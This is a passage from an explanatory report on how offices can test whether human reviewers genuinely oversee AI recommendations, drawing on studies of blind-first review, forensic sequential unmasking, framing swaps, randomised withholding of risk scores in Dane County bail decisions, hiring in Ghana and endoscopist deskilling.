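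The set-up limits the conclusions further. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, and nearly half the sample had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the trend. The mismatched sounds and images arrived together with the drop to 0 per cent, so either or both could have produced the result in the last block. Participants worked in a quiet room with no patient to examine. It is also unusual for a system to go from good to useless within 40 cases, and a real malfunction might be subtler or come and go.

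### Two trials with better systems

Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if doctors answer before or after seeing an AI's opinion, using an AI that was usually right. They gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary references such as medical databases, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers. Physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group each came from.

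The doctors scored 75 per cent on their first answers, given without AI. Those who then saw the AI's opinion reached 82 per cent, and those who saw it first reached 85 per cent. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

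In the group that answered before seeing the AI's opinion, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after doctors saw it and fell in 12. Someone testing oversight would want to read those 12 cases, because doctors may have replaced right answers with wrong ones in some of them. Everett and colleagues call their trial exploratory, and it included too few AI errors to show much about whether doctors would catch them.

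Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, looked at wrong advice more closely. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs, and 153 primary care physicians to name a wider range of skin conditions. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was wrong on two or three of them. The AI gave its prediction either alone or with an explanation, which was a heat map, similar images, or text written by a language model. One group answered before seeing the AI's output and again afterward. The other group saw the output before their first answer, then answered again with it hidden. Everyone answered twice so that neither order required more effort.

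The order did not significantly affect the accuracy of the second answers for either the public or physicians. But it seemed to affect how far people deferred to the AI. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were right only on images the AI also got right. Showing the AI's recommendation first raised the share of deferential people by 8.4 percentage points among the public, which was not statistically significant, and by 19 points among physicians who received language-model explanations.

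*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's DBMI, the lead author's department, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors "depends on thinking for themselves first". That goes further than the preprint's figures allow, because the measure of deference can also count physicians who simply couldn't make the diagnosis. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. A physician with that accuracy who ignored the AI would still get two given images wrong about 78 per cent of the time (0.885 × 0.885). If the AI was also wrong on those two images, the measure could count her as deferential even though she had ignored the AI.

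The same low accuracy may partly explain why the physicians seemed to resist wrong advice, since they had few correct answers that it could change. Measuring how often people keep a correct first judgment avoids this problem, because it excludes cases they would have got wrong without the AI.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes down to how often the AI is right. Suppose that recording a judgment first makes a reviewer less willing to follow any advice that contradicts her, as Fogliato and colleagues found. In an ordinary month, the reviewer from the 100-claim example might see 950 right recommendations and 50 wrong ones. At the same rates as in that example, right advice would contradict her on about 143 claims and wrong advice on about 38. If she became 20 percentage points less likely to follow contrary advice, she would keep about 8 more right answers but miss about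 29 corrections. Her final accuracy would therefore fall by about two percentage points, even though her judgments would be more independent.

A trial with an accurate AI will therefore tend to favour whichever order makes people follow the AI's advice more. This could explain why the AI-first group did better in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the AI alone outperformed the doctors. It also means that the two orders can produce equal overall accuracy, as Xu and colleagues found, even if people handle wrong advice differently.

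This arithmetic can't explain the heart-sound result. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so greater independence should have helped the judge-first group do better there. Their falling confidence is a more likely cause, perhaps together with what they saw after they answered. Everett and colleagues' system compared the doctor's analysis with its own and commented on each diagnosis, which gave the doctor reasons to check against the case. The heart-sound participants saw only "normal" or "abnormal", so they could accept or reject the recommendation but had no reasoning to check.

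Explanations can also mislead, particularly people who cannot evaluate them. In the study by Xu and colleagues, wrong advice lowered the public's accuracy by 14.6 points when given as a bare prediction and by 21.1 points when a language model explained it.

### On every case or on a sample

An office can use blind-first review on every case to try to improve decisions, or on a sample of cases to test whether oversight works. The mixed results weaken the case for the first use much more than the second, because a test doesn't have to improve decisions. Without the first answers, Schlicker and colleagues could not have known that their participants could still classify the sounds, and might have blamed the falling scores on a lack of skill.

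As a remedy, recording a judgment first takes extra time because reviewers must make two decisions on every claim. Schlicker and colleagues point out that it may still help to preserve skills that people would lose by relying on the AI, a benefit that a short experiment cannot show. The first judgment can also become a formality if reviewers enter a quick guess to unlock the recommendation. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 6 of the 43 doctors in the judge-first group did not follow the procedure on every case, even in a supervised session that lasted an hour. Some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answers. Reviewers with forty claims waiting would probably skip the procedure more often.

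Independent first answers can also show the office when the system itself is failing. Suppose reviewers are right on 80 per cent of claims with two possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Their first answers would differ from the recommendation on 26 per cent of claims if the system was 90 per cent accurate, on 44 per cent if it was 60 per cent accurate, and on 80 per cent if it was always wrong. Hardly anyone in the heart-sound experiment noticed the decline unprompted, but a chart of disagreements in the judge-first group would probably have shown it. Overrides would have shown it less clearly, because people gave up some of their right answers. A rise in disagreement would not show whether the system or the reviewers had got worse, so someone would still have to check a few claims against reference answers.

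A test needs only a modest number of claims, as long as the system was wrong on plenty of them. The tester should choose the claims without the reviewers' help, and the software should hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. Reviewers will notice that the recommendation is missing and may guess that someone will score their answers, so the results will probably reflect how they work when they are being careful.

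A reviewer passes if her first answers are right on nearly all the claims, including those the system got wrong. The office then knows that she can judge a claim from the file, at least among the options on the form. To test whether she would question those options, the office would have to ask her to state the problem as well as the answer.

A reviewer who passes by judging claims accurately on her own may still give way when the system contradicts her. The office should report her unaided accuracy separately from how often she keeps a correct first judgment after seeing wrong advice. Even a high score on the second measure may not carry over to ordinary work, because the test made her decide before she saw the recommendation. In ordinary work, the recommendation is already on the screen when she opens the file, and she may approve it without forming a judgment of her own.

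## Reconstructing the problem from the raw file

A reviewer who records her answer before seeing the system's recommendation can still adopt the system's framing of the question. In the earnings claim with the employer's letter, blind-first review would hide the recommendation, but the form would still let her choose only between immediate recovery and recovery in instalments. If she chose instalments and the system had recommended immediate recovery, the office would count her answer as independent judgment, even though the claimant owes nothing.

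*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes how a system can settle much of a case before anyone makes a decision. The system turns need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and opportunity into an eligibility threshold, and people then choose among the options these measures leave. The paper is philosophical and reports no experiment. It focuses mainly on the people affected by decisions, who need room to question how an institution has described their situation. A reviewer who has never questioned that description herself is unlikely to give them that room.

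### The procedure and the score

In a reconstruction, the reviewer gets only the raw file and has to work out what the case is about. She writes down:

- the question that the office has to decide;
- the material facts, with the page where she found each one;
- the options that are still open;
- anything missing from the file that she would need in order to decide.

As in blind-first review, the software locks these answers before it shows the system's output. The tester has to remove more than the summary and the recommendation, because highlighted passages, documents sorted by importance, and even the name of the work queue can reveal the system's framing. A reviewer who opens a file from a queue called "overpayment recovery" will probably start by looking for an overpayment.

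An independent panel prepares the scoring list beforehand, also from the raw file. A fact is material if changing it could change the right decision or the available options. The tester then marks which of these facts the system's summary contains. The ones left over are secondary details, facts in the file that matter but that the recommendation does not mention. The key measure is

recovery rate = secondary details that the reviewer lists / secondary details in the file

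Suppose the panel finds 12 material facts in the earnings claim and the summary contains 9 of them. It omits the employer's letter, a bank statement showing one wage payment where the tax records show two, and a note of a phone call in which the claimant questioned the figures. A reviewer might do as follows:

| | Raw file only | Summary read first |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the summary (9) | 7 | 9 |
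| Secondary details (3) | 2 | 0 |
| All material facts (12) | 9 | 9 |

Her total is 75 per cent whether or not she reads the summary, but her recovery rate falls from 67 per cent to zero when she does, because she then lists only what the system has already supplied.

A reviewer can read a file for the first time only once, so a real test would randomly assign different reviewers to read it with or without the summary. It would also need many files, because each has only three secondary details, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around 2 out of 3 (about 21 to 94 per cent) overlaps with the interval around 0 out of 3. Twenty such files would supply 60 secondary details, but these would be weaker evidence than 60 independent ones, because a reviewer who skips the correspondence will miss every detail in it.

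A reviewer could get a perfect recovery rate by copying out the whole file, so the tester should limit the length of each reviewer's list or also report what share of the facts on it are material. The panel should mark any fact that would change the decision by itself, and the tester should score those facts separately. For example, the employer's letter settles the earnings claim, while the phone call only supports it. Two people who don't know which reviewers saw the summary should match the reviewers' wording to the panel's list.

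To score the question and the options, the tester only needs to check whether she asked if there was an overpayment at all and whether she listed cancelling the debt as an option. To test whether she notices gaps, the tester can remove a document that the decision requires, such as the payslip for a disputed month, and see whether she asks for it.

Like blind-first review, reconstruction measures capacity. A freeze probe is better suited to measuring practice.

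### When experts frame the case differently

Some files have no single right list of relevant facts. Suppose a claimant's partner stays with her four nights a week. One expert asks whether they live together as a couple, in which case his earnings count. Another asks whether the money he gives her is income. A third finds a letter from two years ago in which an official told her the arrangement was allowed, and asks whether the office may recover anything. The partner's tenancy agreement is central to the first question but hardly matters to the third.

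The panel members should therefore write their lists separately before discussing them. The facts that most members consider material can form a core list, which the tester uses to calculate the recovery rate. The tester can accept any framing of the question that at least one expert proposed and the others found defensible.

The overlap between the experts also shows what score is realistic. If each expert lists, on average, 70 per cent of the facts on a colleague's list, a reviewer who lists 65 per cent does almost as well as an expert. On files like these, it may be more useful to score whether the reviewer saw that the case raised more than one question and referred it to someone senior.

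A core list may leave out the most important fact because only one expert noticed it. The panel should discuss any fact that only one expert noticed before voting it off the list.

### The Mayfield fingerprint error

Forensic science has the fullest precedent for controlling what people know when they first look at the evidence. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, senior fingerprint examiners at the FBI wrongly concluded with "100%" certainty that a print from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer from Oregon. A review by the Office of the Inspector General concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, had contributed to the error.

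*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) identifies several ways bias could have entered the case. A computer search of a fingerprint database had picked out Mayfield's print as similar, and the rankings from such searches can influence the people who check them. The examiners then analysed his prints alongside the print from the scene without first evaluating each one separately. The Inspector General concluded that this probably encouraged circular reasoning. An examiner who has just seen a clear ridge in the suspect's print may read a smudge in the print from the scene as the same ridge.

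According to Quigley-McBride and colleagues, the examiners also knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list, and those who verified the match knew what the first examiner had concluded. The same thing could easily happen at the benefits office. Its system suggests an overpayment, and the reviewer reads the payslips with the summary beside them. The file also contains an old fraud warning, and a second official can see the decision before she countersigns it.

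### Linear sequential unmasking

The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking in a *Letter to the Editor* (2015) of the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*. For a fingerprint, it works roughly like this:

1. Someone other than the examiner screens the case information and holds back anything that the comparison does not require.
2. The examiner studies the print from the scene by itself and documents its features.
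3. Only then does she see the suspect's print and compare the two.
4. If she changes her analysis of the first print after seeing the suspect's, she records the change.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues add that verification works best when the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion.

The method was designed for comparing patterns, such as fingerprints, bullets and handwriting. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended it to all forensic work. The expanded version is also meant to reduce inconsistency, which can occur without any bias. In one study that Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite, fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached different conclusions 10 per cent of the time.

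Under the expanded version, the laboratory decides in advance what the examiner will see and in what order. It considers how strongly each item pushes towards a conclusion (biasing power), how few ways there are to interpret it (objectivity), and how essential it is to the task (relevance). Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned this into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5. They reversed two of the scales, so that a high number is always a reason for caution. Their ratings include these:

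| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision on the same material | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

An AI summary seems most similar to the database rankings. The reviewer will need it at some point, but it could sway their judgment, so it should come last, after the bank statements, the letters and the claimant's own account.

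The evidence that context biases examiners is much stronger than the evidence that this method fixes the problem. Quigley-McBride and colleagues list experiments in which irrelevant information influenced experts in fingerprints, ballistics, bloodstain patterns and forensic pathology, among other fields. But when the research centre CSAFE publicised the worksheet, Quigley-McBride was still looking for laboratories to test it in practice. Another technique, the evidence lineup, mixes the suspect's print with prints from other people. Quigley-McBride and colleagues attribute its benefit to examiners setting a higher threshold for declaring a match. A higher threshold would have helped Mayfield, but it does not improve sensitivity.

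Examiners object that they sometimes need the context. Quigley-McBride and colleagues accept this, noting that the type of crime is very relevant to a bloodstain analyst, though not to a fingerprint analyst. A pathologist can describe a skull fracture without knowing that the body lay at the foot of a staircase, but without that information she can say much less about how the person died. The expanded method lets her have it after she has recorded the injury. This answers the objection well when she can describe the evidence without the history, but less well when she needs the history to decide what to look for, such as which poisons to test for.

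Benefits reviewers face the same difficulty, because they can't tell what matters in a forty-page file without knowing what the claimant applied for. A sensible rule is to keep the claimant's request in the file and remove the system's conclusion.

The forensic precedent covers only part of what reconstruction is meant to test. A fingerprint examiner already knows the question, which is whether two prints came from the same finger, and unmasking protects how she answers it. A benefits reviewer may also have to work out what the question is, and the forensic studies don't show how well people do that.

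### When the system gives its reasons

Many AI systems explain their recommendations, which should in principle make mistakes easier to spot. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a competition for health projects. Some evaluators worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, either alone or with a written rationale.

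Across 3,002 screening decisions, evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely to side with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. The rationales increased agreement further but did not improve decisions compared with the recommendation alone. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier working paper on the experiment, found that evaluators followed recommendations with rationales 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, and no more often on objective ones. Experts and non-experts responded alike.

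The versions of the study differ on whether people did better with the rationales than with no AI. The 2025 conference paper reports that both kinds of AI help improved on unaided screening. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes newer results in which only recommendations without rationales improved quality. It also reports that the rationales led evaluators to reject more entries that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. The study used the panel's opinion as the reference answer, so nobody knows whether the rejected entries would have succeeded.

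The evaluators may have judged the coherence of the rationale instead of the entry itself. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed more when rationales were persuasive or consistent across criteria. In the eye-tracking study *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations similarly drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to check, although they did not significantly change how much advice people accepted.

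Other recent experiments found modest effects. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations somewhat increased reliance on the AI without substantially changing accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice (74.6 per cent, up from 69.9 per cent). People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent).

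Explanations can help, though. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5 per cent of its mistakes, while those who also saw a language model's explanation corrected 47.5 per cent. The second group also agreed more often with the AI's correct answers, so they were better at telling when it was right.

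The likely difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against a few lines of text. An explanation of the earnings claim could reach the wrong conclusion by leaving out the employer's letter, even if every sentence in it is accurate. The reviewer would have to find the letter to see the error.

### Hearing both sides, and checking afterwards

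A reviewer who has read the summary could still try to correct for its influence, either by considering the opposite case or by doing her own research. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches. The paper is part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four hard questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI's answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants gave an answer with a probability, then questioned the AI in a chat and could revise. Before the chat, half had to read the AI's arguments for both answers.

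Accuracy rose from about 55 per cent to 71 per cent, still below the AI's 75 per cent. Reading both arguments made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but it made people defer less to the AI. Those who read both roughly tripled the odds they gave to the AI's preferred answer, while the others multiplied them by five. Those who read both were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, without a matching loss on the ones it got right.

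This is encouraging, but it comes from an exploratory analysis, and the probabilities these participants gave were less accurate overall. In 20 of the 72 conversations in which participants overcame a wrong answer, the AI also argued for the correct answer in the chat after getting it wrong beforehand.

Both arguments also concerned the two answers already on the screen. If the benefits system produced an argument for recovering the money at once and then one for instalments, the reviewer would see both sides of how to recover the money, which is the wrong question.

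The second study gave people more time and access to outside sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants stated their initial confidence, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

The list did not help. Participants who had it got 73 per cent right, those without it got 74 per cent, and GPT-4 got 75 per cent. Experts thought that only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert's research.

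After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who stood to earn an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. Similarly, a benefits reviewer who reads that earnings exceeded the limit in May could confirm the figure on the May payslip and trust the recommendation more, even though the letter that refutes it is three pages later.

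Ten other people answered the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and got 73 per cent right. Two of them outscored all 106 people in the main study, and two did very badly. Because the group was so small and not randomly assigned, the result cannot show that people research better without AI. But it does give the office a reason to have reviewers read the file before the summary.

### Swapping the framing

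Reconstruction tests whether a reviewer can find the problem alone, while a framing-swap test measures how much the system's wording affects her decisions when she works as usual. In a framing-swap test, the office randomly assigns reviewers different wordings of the system's output for the same cases and compares their decisions.

For the earnings claim, one version could read "Overpayment of €2,400: recover at once or in instalments". The other could read "Earnings mismatch of €2,400: establish whether the claimant was overpaid". Both versions must contain the same facts, or the test would measure the effect of extra information. Both should also let the reviewer enter a decision that isn't listed.

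Suppose the office runs 40 past claims of this kind, with two reviewers for each wording, giving 80 decisions per wording. Reviewers order recovery in 60 decisions (75 per cent) under the "overpayment" wording and 36 (45 per cent) under the "mismatch" wording. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 44 points if the decisions are independent.

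The office can use this to work out a minimum error rate without any reference answers. If each claim has one right answer, the two groups cannot both be right where they differ, so their error rates add up to at least 30 points. Reviewers therefore make the wrong decision at least 15 per cent of the time on average. The true figure could be much higher, since the test doesn't detect errors that both groups make. For example, if neither wording leads anyone to open the employer's letter, the two groups could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

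*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes something close to a framing swap, but with consumers. Participants shifted towards the more sustainable option when explanations described a benefit or mentioned what other people choose. With explanations that did neither, they chose at chance level. The length of the explanations did not explain the difference.

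The experiment in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) varied the kind of advice as well as its wording. Physicians chose the optimal treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 56.3 per cent of the time when the AI recommended a treatment and 42.9 per cent of the time when it listed options to avoid. They did better with the more directive format, even though always following its recommendations would have led to the optimal treatment less than a third of the time. Concerns about framing therefore do not justify a general preference for vague advice.

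In that experiment, none of the formats led to decisions significantly different from those of physicians who worked without the AI. The benefits office would also need a group working without the AI. The 30-point gap shows that wording matters, but without such a group the office can't tell whether the "overpayment" version pushes reviewers towards recovery or the "mismatch" version holds them back.

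## Withholding the AI system for a random share of cases

In a withholding test, software hides the AI system's output on some claims to show what reviewers decide without it. The software has to pick those claims at random so that they are comparable to the rest. If the office withheld the output only when the system was down for maintenance, or only from its most experienced staff, a difference in accuracy could come from the day or the staff rather than from the AI system.

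The full design compares three arrangements: the reviewer alone, the reviewer with the system, and the system alone. The office doesn't have to let the system decide anyone's claim to include the last one. It can run the system silently, which means storing a recommendation that nobody sees, and score it later against the reference answers. Two subtractions then give the results:

value of the review step = accuracy with review − accuracy of the system alone

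effect of the system = accuracy with the system − accuracy without it

These are the comparisons behind Schlicker and colleagues' two criteria, expressed as amounts. Suppose the office randomly splits 600 claims between reviewers working alone and reviewers using the system:

| | Claims | Decided correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 300 | 264 | 88% |
| Reviewer with the system | 300 | 285 | 95% |
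| System alone, on the claims in the row above | 300 | 285 | 95% |

The effect of the system is 7 percentage points, and the value of the review step is zero. Reviewers overrode 12 recommendations, 6 wrong and 6 right. A manager who saw only the first two rows would learn that staff do better with the system, and could easily take that as proof that the review step works too.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the system runs from about 3 to 11 points. The interval for the review step is narrower, from about −2 to 2 points, because both figures come from the same 300 claims. Even so, an effect of 2 points would be 20 claims a month in this office.

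The office also has to decide whether to randomise claims or reviewers. If it randomises claims, each reviewer works both with and without the system, which cancels out differences in ability. But reviewers may apply what they have learned from the system to claims where it is hidden. Randomising reviewers avoids this but requires many more of them, because a few unusually good reviewers in one group could skew the result.

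### How many organisations make the comparison

The software vendor TinyFish claims on its blog that 74 per cent of 86 deployed agent systems in a survey relied on human verification, and that none compared results with and without it. The first claim needs correcting, and the survey does not support the second.

The survey is by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They received 306 responses from people who build AI agents and kept the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and only 31 of the 86 respondents answered the one about checking methods. The 74 per cent is therefore 23 people out of 31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 57 to 86 per cent. Respondents could tick several methods, and the human ones included expert review, crowdsourced ratings and red teaming (trying to make the system fail).

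In the questionnaire, 38.7 per cent of respondents said they had compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, such as older software or people doing the work. No question covered whether anyone had compared results with and without human review.

It still seems likely that few organisations measure the value of review. Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and 15 had no benchmark set, meaning a fixed collection of tasks with expected outputs. Without a set like this, a team can't calculate how accurate its system is with or without a reviewer. Teams without benchmarks relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. An organisation that already runs A/B tests could use the same software to withhold a recommendation.

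### The risk score in Dane County

The courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, took part in a withholding test on real decisions from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go free on a signed promise to return to court (a signature bond) or must first deposit money (cash bail). The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points formula that uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and it comes with a recommendation about bail.

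In the experiment that Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. In all cases, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family.

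In the first 1,891 cases, the printout made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. Staff calculated the score for every case, so Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, could compare the judge's decisions with the recommendation even in cases where the judge didn't see it. The decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases with the printout and 69.9 per cent without it.

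The cases in which the score was withheld show that most of the 75.5 per cent agreement between the judge and the score would have happened anyway. A court that gave the judge a score in every case would see only the agreement rate, and might conclude that the judge mostly followed the score. Withholding recommendations in a random share of cases would also help the Spanish police force that accepted 95 per cent of VioGén's recommendations.

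### Outcomes that nobody can observe

It is harder to say whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as a mistake if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond. But once the judge sets cash bail, nobody can find out what the person would have done without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The benefits office has a version of the same problem because it learns little about the claimants it refuses.

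Random assignment solves part of the problem. Take missed court dates. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would return to court on a signature bond. The judge gives some of these people signature bonds and gives the rest cash bail that they did not need. If the score reduces the share who get a signature bond and return, it must increase the share who get unnecessary bail by the same amount:

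change in unnecessary bail = share released on a signature bond who returned, without the score − the same share with the score

Both shares are out of all cases in the group. The counts that Imai and colleagues published allow a rough calculation:

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, returned to court | 487 (51.6%) | 484 (51.1%) |
| Signature bond, missed court | 218 (23.1%) | 221 (23.3%) |

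Unnecessary bail rose by about 0.6 points and mistaken releases by about 0.2, so the judge's total error rate rose by roughly 0.8 points, which is far too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The calculation gives the change in the error rate even though nobody knows the error rate in either group. Ben-Michael and colleagues, in a more careful estimate that adjusts for differences between the people arrested, also found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

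Ben-Michael and colleagues could not calculate the accuracy of the score alone in this way, because judges made every bail decision. In 9.4 per cent of cases in the group without the printout, the score recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail, so it is unknown how these people would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculated a best and a worst case for the score. The best case assumes that all of these people would have behaved well, which would make the score right and the judge wrong every time. The worst case assumes that they all would have misbehaved.

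Each unknown case moves the comparison by two errors, because one of the pair gains an error and the other loses one. Using that group alone, the range between best and worst is therefore about 19 points wide. With the printout, the judge made this kind of decision in only 7.4 per cent of cases. Because the two groups are alike on average, the extra outcomes observed with the printout narrow the range to 15 points or less.

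Even with this uncertainty, the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge did, with or without the printout. The score's overall error rate was also significantly higher for new violent crimes. So in Dane County the review step seems to have helped while the system had almost no effect, the reverse of the benefits office example. The ranking depends partly on how much each error matters. For missed court dates, the evidence that the judge working alone does better than the score alone is clear only if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date.

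A silent comparison can also include systems that did not exist during the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues later gave the same case information to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, which also recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judge imposed it. This result is weak evidence about newer models, but the office could use the same method to test a new supplier's system on old claims.

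The results above come from the trial's first year. The final report, summarised by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found a modest but significant shift in judges' decisions towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 per cent received signature bonds when the judge had the printout and 58 per cent when the judge did not. In the group with the printout, 28 per cent of people went on to commit a new crime, against 27 per cent in the other group. New crime, missed court dates and racial disparities did not differ significantly between the groups.

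Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of those arrested. If the second explanation is right, even perfect advice about bail could hardly have reduced crime. A tester who relies on later outcomes can therefore wrongly conclude that a reviewer or a system adds nothing, when the decision itself makes no difference to those outcomes.

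The county ended randomization before these results were available. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that judges would receive the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The researchers still had two years of follow-up to complete.

### Three ways to screen job applicants

Unlike the Dane County trial, a hiring experiment in Ghana included a group in which the AI system made the decision. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) describes the experiment, which was run with a non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools. The 697 applicants each wrote six short essays, graded from 1 to 5, and needed a total of 18 to reach an interview day. The researchers randomly decided whose grades would count: those of staff working alone, those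 of staff who saw GPT-4's grades, or those of GPT-4 alone. The interviewers had not graded the essays and didn't know whose grades had counted for each applicant.

The following rates, which adjust for some differences between applicants, are shares of everyone assigned to each route:

| | Staff alone | Staff with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to interview | 59% | 65% | 89% |
| Offered a job | 21% | 26% | 38% |
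| Hired | 15% | 17% | 26% |

The system raised the hiring rate by about 2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff review lowered the rate by about 9 points, which was statistically significant. On these figures, the organisation would have hired more people without staff involvement in the screening.

Much of that gap arises, though, because GPT-4 invited nearly nine applicants in ten to interview, and only people who were interviewed could be hired. Dividing offers by invitations gives about 35 offers per 100 invitations for staff alone, 39 for staff with GPT-4 and 43 for GPT-4 alone. These rates differ much less, and they don't account for the cost of interviewing more people. When Awuah and colleagues compared only the highest-ranked applicants from each route, GPT-4 alone still did significantly better than staff alone, but not significantly better than staff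 with GPT-4. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's screening led to more hires, but weaker evidence that the staff's changes made its ranking worse. It provides no evidence about how well the people hired went on to teach.

The staff didn't rubber-stamp GPT-4's grades. As in blind-first review, they entered their own grade before seeing GPT-4's, and when the two differed, they chose a final grade other than GPT-4's in 81 per cent of cases. Many of these overrides may have reflected one person's taste, since two members of staff who graded the same essay independently agreed only 44 per cent of the time. The high override rate may therefore be weaker evidence of vigorous oversight than it would usually be taken to be.

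The experiment also shows why an office needs some claims on which reviewers expect no help from the AI system. Staff knew from the start whether they would see GPT-4's grade for an application, and when they expected to see it, they spent about 10 per cent less time reaching their own first grade. First judgments recorded just before the system's answer appears may therefore understate how carefully people work without it.

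### Testing whether reviewers have lost skill

An office that repeats a withholding test can see whether its reviewers are getting worse at working alone, the danger that Bainbridge described in 1983. Ordinary results would not show the decline as long as the system worked.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and withheld it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

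Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If the AI caused the drop, a few months of using it made experienced doctors miss growths they would previously have found.

The study can't establish that cause, because it compares two periods and the centres did not choose at random when to introduce the AI. Different patients may have come in the later months. The doctors were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths even if they had never used AI. Even if the AI was responsible, three months is too short to distinguish a lost skill from a habit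 of looking less carefully, which might disappear after a week without the system.

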